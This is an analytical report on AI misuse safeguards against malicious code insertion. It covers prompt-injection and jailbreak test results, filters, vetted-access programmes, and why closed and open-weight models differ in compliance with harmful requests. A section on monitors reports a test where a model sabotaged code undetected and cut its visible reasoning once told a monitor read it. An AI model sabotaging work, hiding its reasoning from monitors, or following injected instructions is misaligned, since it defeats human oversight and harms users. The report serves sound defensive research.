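How well safeguards work also depends on how many useful answers an attacker needs. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need tailored help with many steps. A malicious insertion may take only one or two lines of code, so one useful answer could be enough.

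A filter has more chances to stop a larger insertion, because the work takes more steps. If a coding agent needs 20 steps and a filter has an independent 5% chance of stopping each one, about 36% of attempts will complete all 20 (0.95²⁰).

### Prompt injection

Repeated attempts also make prompt injection more likely to succeed. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of queries in which the model resisted them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If the queries were independent, an agent's chance of following at least one of 100 such instructions would have fallen from 98% to 19%.

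OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so attackers using other methods may do better. Tests by Gray Swan, which is outside OpenAI, gave less favorable results. Its 1,810 attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, with goals such as stealing data or taking over a system. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with safeguards on, so its result combines the model's own resistance with the effect of the safeguards.

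Account bans offer little protection when an attacker hides instructions in a software project, because the developer's own agent reads them and the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider. If thousands of developers use the same poisoned project, each of their agents gives the attacker another chance.

### Claude with and without its filters

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1, the public version, as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers on top. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The underlying model doesn't seem to have become much more resistant to misuse, so most of the added protection in the public version has to come from the classifiers.

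Claude Sonnet 5 improved at refusing malicious coding requests. Anthropic says it also tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models. For example, it may ask what a program is for before starting work. This could help when a request to insert malicious code is worded neutrally, although an attacker can lie about the purpose.

When Fable's classifiers detect that a request concerns cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice, according to the announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Researchers who ignore these notices could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable.

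Passing a request from Fable to Opus 4.8 keeps Fable's most advanced hacking skills from attackers while still giving innocent users an answer. It offers much less protection against malicious insertion, because Opus 4.8 should have no trouble adding a few malicious lines to a payroll program. The main remaining barrier is Opus 4.8's own refusal training.

### Malicious changes that resemble normal work

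OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial institutions that causes billions of dollars in damage. Corrupting one company's payroll program is a far smaller attack. OpenAI's general rules may still lead Astra to refuse such a request, but safeguards designed for the worst cyberattacks won't necessarily prevent a small malicious insertion.

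OpenAI says the default version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. This is a reasonable limit on help with hacking, but it is less useful against inserting malicious code, because a malicious change can look like a patch.

OpenAI has also tested whether automated monitors detect harmful changes. It gave Astra harmless coding tasks along with an instruction, hidden from the monitors, to do something harmful. In one published example, Astra sabotaged the code with a small change that didn't affect normal operation. The monitor had access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions, but didn't rate the change suspicious enough to flag.

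Monitors did much better against a conspicuous attack. When OpenAI instructed Astra to break into a planted server, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning also caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra about that monitor. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks, so the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks.

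In many misuse cases, a monitor could also read the attacker's request, which would make malicious code easier to detect than in the sabotage test. But if the attacker splits the work into routine tickets, as Steinberg and Gal did, the requests look innocent and the monitor has to judge the code. OpenAI recognises that users can combine permissible steps into something harmful. It has given its monitors more context for high-risk users, but an attacker with a clean record may avoid that scrutiny.

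OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, when agents attacked outside systems during a hacking evaluation. That is plausible for an attack on that scale, but it is easier to stop an attack in a test once you know what it looked like. The tests are also weak evidence of whether the safeguards would stop a model from adding a few malicious lines to an otherwise useful program.

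### The cost to legitimate security work

Filters strict enough to catch most attackers also hinder defenders. For Claude Fable 5, the size of this problem depends heavily on whose work researchers count. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure for all users, while *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

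| Who measured it | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in which Opus 4.8 took over at least once | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index that went to Opus 4.8 | About 8% |
| Vals AI | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The average user rarely triggers the filters, but someone who works in security may trigger them constantly. Anthropic's figure may include some malicious sessions, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, though most of the flagged sessions were probably innocent. If 5% of sessions triggered a filter and one session in a thousand was malicious, about 98% of the flagged sessions would be innocent even if the filter caught every attacker. Banning everyone who triggered it would therefore mostly punish innocent users, so sending their requests to a weaker model is much easier to justify.

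Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's safeguards are stricter than ideal and sometimes react to harmless requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Even so, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests overall than its predecessors, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests on general policy topics.

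Access programmes are meant to reduce how often safeguards block defenders, by placing fewer restrictions on those who have been vetted. OpenAI planned to use Daybreak to let vetted defenders analyse malware, develop ways to detect attacks, and use working exploits to confirm that vulnerabilities are real. Someone investigating a suspected malicious insertion could need to do all three. Until they get access, defenders may have to use a weaker model or an open-weight one, as Hugging Face did when closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation.

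Vetted access also makes published skill scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's results for Astra on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an attacker could get from an ordinary account.

A stolen Daybreak account would be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. A provider that relaxes filters for vetted defenders therefore still has to monitor how they use the model.

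## Why success rates differ between closed and open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it answers, because the same weights produce the same range of answers on any computer. If open-weight models comply with harmful requests more often than closed models, the cause must be another difference between the two groups. Possible causes are skill, refusal training, outside filters, safeguard removal, model size, release date and developer. Several of these have large effects when researchers change them one at a time, but their contributions to the gaps in published benchmarks are much harder to measure because those benchmarks rarely hold the other factors constant.

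### Small open models against large closed ones

Closed models refused 11 to 16 percentage points more often in MalwareBench and MoCHA, although the two groups' ranges overlapped heavily. Both benchmarks also tested many small open-weight models, which could create a gap by itself. Suppose that every small model refuses 20% of harmful requests and every large one refuses 50%, whether or not its weights are public:

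| Invented benchmark | Large models | Small models | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 9 | 1 | 47% |
| Open-weight | 3 | 7 | 29% |

The closed models come out 18 points ahead even though open weights have no effect at all.

Correcting for size wouldn't solve the problem in a real benchmark, because larger models are usually more skilled and tend to come from richer companies, which can spend more on refusal training. If a large model is closed, it may also have a separate filter.

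In MalwareBench, o1-preview refused more than twice as many jailbroken requests as DeepSeek-R1. Skill is unlikely to explain that gap, because the two models gave about equally useful answers. They still differ in developer, refusal training and possibly filters.

A fair comparison would give closed and open-weight models the same requests, agent framework and number of attempts, and would check the judge's accuracy on each. It would also match the number of conversation turns, because this can affect success rates. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which tested only open-weight models, attacks spread over several turns succeeded up to 92.78% of the time, much more often than single-message attacks.

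Closed and open-weight models usually can't be matched on size, because developers rarely reveal the size of closed models. They are also hard to match on both skill and release date. The best open-weight models are months behind, so a closed model of equal skill will usually be older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, puts the leading American models about eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones in general ability.

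Researchers should switch filters off for both kinds of model when they want to find out whether closed models have better refusal training. If they want to find out what an attacker can get from each model, they should leave the closed model's filters on and run the open-weight model without any, since that is what the attacker would face.

### Model size and family

Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of model size in *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*. They wrote 509 harmful software-engineering requests by hand: 165 about copyright, such as defeating copy protection, 155 about malware, and 189 about unfair or dangerous uses, such as biased code. None of these categories' 26 subcategories covers adding a harmful function to someone else's software.

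The researchers sent the requests to 70 closed and open-weight models with 3 to 504 billion parameters. They sorted the answers into refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers with a warning and harmful answers without one. Three of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers by hand, and their agreement scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on those labels then sorted the rest. In tests, classifiers of this kind scored about 0.82 for agreement with the human labels.

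Larger models gave fewer harmful answers without a warning (a correlation of −0.27) and refused slightly more often (0.21). Size accounts for only about 7% and 4% of the variation in these two rates (the squares of the correlations). The link with refusals could easily be chance. With 70 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the threshold is higher here because the researchers had to leave out models of unknown size. Size had practically no correlation with harmless answers (−0.01), although the paper's abstract says that larger models tend to be more helpful.

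Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that size may not be the cause, since organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work. They excluded models that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens, which probably ruled out the most capable closed models of the time.

Comparing models within one family is a better test of the effect of size, because the developer stays the same. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study of the safety gap, Llama models with their safeguards intact showed no steady trend in compliance as size increased. Qwen models complied less as size increased to 7 billion parameters, but compliance didn't fall further in larger models. Size may therefore matter mostly among very small models, though not in the Llama family.

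The differences between families in the *Code Red!* study are easier to interpret. Google's second generation of Gemma models gave fewer harmful answers than the first. Most models that other groups had trained further were more harmful than the originals, including Dolphin and OpenHermes, whose makers had deliberately trained them on data without refusals. Perplexity's versions of Llama, however, behaved much like the originals. Because each further-trained model is compared with the model it was built from, the added training is the likely cause of any difference.

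The researchers also tried to make ten models more harmful by adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. This had little effect, so small differences in those settings are unlikely to explain the gap between closed and open-weight models.

### DeepSeek against American models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three open-weight DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. One test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. Another measured agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, such as running malicious code. The tests ran in a simulated environment.

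The table combines CAISI's jailbreak result with two hijacking results, one from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and one from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
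| Tried to steal two-factor login codes when attacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Wrote phishing emails when attacked | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) |

Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents running leading American models.

These gaps are far larger than those in MalwareBench and MoCHA, but they don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, because the American group includes gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the 8% is an unweighted average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Open weights alone therefore can't explain DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate.

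The four reference models also all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results are weak evidence about models from Google, Meta or xAI. Tom's Hardware points out that the evaluation didn't include DeepSeek's V3.2, released the same week. CAISI's task was to compare American and Chinese AI, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This context helps explain why CAISI grouped the models by country, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

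Filters may also have affected the results. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from their weights and so measured the models themselves. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

Struppek and colleagues independently support the finding that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak. In their tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, refused every direct harmful request, but low-skill attackers using jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

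### CAISI's newer tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese open-weight models differ widely. It used 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, including sabotage and writing attack code. The testers sent each request first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Small differences between models mean little, because each of the 30 requests accounts for more than three percentage points.

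GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when the purpose wasn't openly malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing exploits. Inserting malicious code can also look like ordinary work, so these tasks may be a better indication of whether GLM-5.2 would help with it than the 30 openly malicious requests.

To test for hijacking, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept looking for better attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the instructions.

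A model that resists public attacks may still be vulnerable to custom ones. The attacks that Yang and colleagues hid in software projects succeeded against GLM-5.2 about half the time. Those attacks used disguised code, so this result isn't directly comparable with results from public attacks.

CAISI's safety tests compared closed American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, with open-weight Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users face, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters. This is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker would encounter, but it is worse than the 2025 evaluation for explaining why success rates differ, because the two groups differed in country, developer, access to weights and filters all at once. The tests included no American open-weight model to help separate these factors.

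CAISI could run a better comparison with models it already has. It judged GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 about equal in cyber skill, so testing Opus 4.6 without its filters would remove the differences in skill and filtering. Testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service would also help, because CAISI warns that hosted versions may give different results.

CAISI's skill tests are easier to interpret because CAISI switched off the closed models' filters. On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome vulnerabilities that the testers also gave Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never refused the ExploitBench tasks in the safety test, so its lower score probably reflects a lack of skill. The closed models' refusal training was still active, and any refusals would have lowered their scores and made the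 gap look smaller than it was.

The same month, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. But they had switched off the closed models' filters, so the result doesn't show how Kimi K3's safeguards compare with those of the closed models.

### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to isolate a cause is to compare a model with an altered version of itself. Further training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate in MoCHA by about 31 points, and Carleo and colleagues eliminated the same model's refusals by removing its safeguards. Both changes are much larger than the gap between closed and open-weight models in the 2025 benchmarks.

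This proves that refusal training can create a gap of that size, but not that it created the one in the benchmarks. Removing safeguards can't have contributed much to the benchmark gap, because the benchmarks mostly tested models as their developers released them.

The evidence on filters is less reliable. If the "nosafe" version of GPT-4o in MalwareBench had its filter off, the filter raised the model's refusal rate by 11.3 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between closed and open-weight models in that test. Filters could explain much of the gap if they raised other closed models' refusal rates by as much, but nobody has published a comparison of those models with and without their filters.

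Filters can also block attacks on open-weight models. CL Security Labs, a little-known testing group, reports that no attacks on a 405-billion-parameter model succeeded through a shared service run by the hosting company Together AI, while 26.6% succeeded on a dedicated server. The group attributes the difference to filtering by the host. If that is right, benchmarks that test open-weight models through a filtered service may make them look much safer than downloaded copies would be.

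*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) also tested one model with and without a provider's filter. But only the filtered version used extended reasoning, so it's unclear whether the filter or the reasoning caused the difference in results.

Release date alone is a poor explanation, because newer models aren't always safer. Yang and colleagues' attacks succeeded about half as often against GLM-5.3 as against GLM-5.2, but OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance got worse after GPT-6 Astra. CAISI and CL Security Labs, which used different attacks, disagreed about R1-0528, an update to DeepSeek's R1. CAISI considered it the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, but CL Security Labs found that attacks succeeded against it 16.7% of the time, up from 7.1% for the original R1.

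In the tests by Yang and colleagues, which developer made the model mattered more than whether its weights were public. But developers make many choices about training data, refusal training and testing, and we can't tell from these results which choice made the difference.

### Which models attackers use

Criminals' choice of AI models provides a check on the benchmarks, because attackers want working code and will tolerate some refusals to get it. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 AI services and projects built for malicious purposes, found in 2023 on criminal marketplaces and two public chatbot-hosting sites. About 93% offered to write malicious code, and many also wrote phishing emails or built scam websites.

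Jailbroken closed models were far more common than uncensored open-weight ones. According to the published details, 196 of the 198 projects on the hosting sites ran on OpenAI or Anthropic models, and two used Pygmalion-13B, an uncensored open-weight model. The researchers identified the model behind seven of the 14 commercial services. Six used OpenAI models and one used an uncensored version of Llama 2.

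Lin and colleagues apply "uncensored" to open-weight models and also to Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, closed OpenAI models that they class as having no training to avoid harmful answers. Counting every uncensored model as open-weight would therefore greatly exaggerate how many services used open weights.

The table shows how the seven services responded to test requests for malicious code. It gives the share of all requests that produced code in the expected format, and the share where the code also compiled, meaning it passed basic checks for errors.

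| Service | Model behind it | Returned code | Code compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 78% | 67% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 35% | 22% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 14% | 5% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | 100% | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (closed) | 89% | 52% |
| FreedomGPT | Llama 2, uncensored (open-weight) | 90% | 21% |

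FreedomGPT nearly always returned code, but less than a quarter of it compiled. EscapeGPT returned code less often but produced three times as much code that compiled. In 2023, a criminal could get more compilable code from a more capable closed model, even if it sometimes refused, than from a weaker open-weight model that rarely refused.

The setup around a model also matters a lot. Among the three services built on GPT-3.5, the share of requests that produced compilable code ranged from 5% to 67%, perhaps because some jailbreaks worked much better than others. The services may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

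Compiling is a low bar, however. The researchers ran 22 exploits that were meant for two real vulnerabilities and had compiled, and none worked.

A company can disable criminal services built on its closed model by retiring the model, but it can't do this to services running a downloaded model. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 in January 2024.

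The study does not reliably show how often attackers choose closed or open-weight models today. Nearly all its cases came from two hosting sites where closed models were easy to use, and the search could not have found criminals who ran a downloaded model privately. Open-weight models have also become far more skilled, so attackers now give up much less skill by choosing them. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

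Reports from 2025 and 2026 mention both closed and open-weight models. Forkast writes that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented attackers who specifically chose DeepSeek. According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), attackers in recent breaches tricked models into helping by pretending to do legitimate defensive work. This pretense is a way around refusals, so attackers wouldn't need it with an uncensored model.

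Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Counting such reports would probably overstate the share of attacks that use closed models, because a company can see how people misuse its own service but not how they use models downloaded to private machines. There is even less public evidence on which models attackers choose for tampering with existing software, so any ranking would be guesswork.

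### How well the evidence isolates each cause

| Cause | Most useful evidence | Does it isolate the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of exploit milestones, and three closed models reached 38.1–57.2% with filters off (CAISI) | Largely, for working exploits. It doesn't explain differences in refusal. |
| Refusal training | Further training raised one Qwen model's refusal rate from 49.0% to 79.8% | Yes, for that model. Its share of the gap between closed and open-weight models is unknown. |
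| Outside filters | GPT-4o refused 65.5% of jailbroken requests, and a "nosafe" version refused 54.2% | Probably, if the label means that a filter was off. |
| Safeguard removal | The same Qwen model went from refusing every request to refusing none in another test | Yes, but it explains little of the gap between models as released. |
| Model size | Larger models gave slightly fewer harmful answers (Al-Kaswan and colleagues), but Llama models showed no steady trend | No. Size is mixed up with developer and budget across families. |
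| Release date | Attacks on GLM-5.3 succeeded about half as often as on GLM-5.2 | No. The training changed between versions, and some newer models from other developers got worse. |
| Developer | The same attacks succeeded twice as often against DeepSeek V4-Flash as against GLM-5.3, both open-weight | Partly. It rules out open weights as the cause but not differences in skill or training. |
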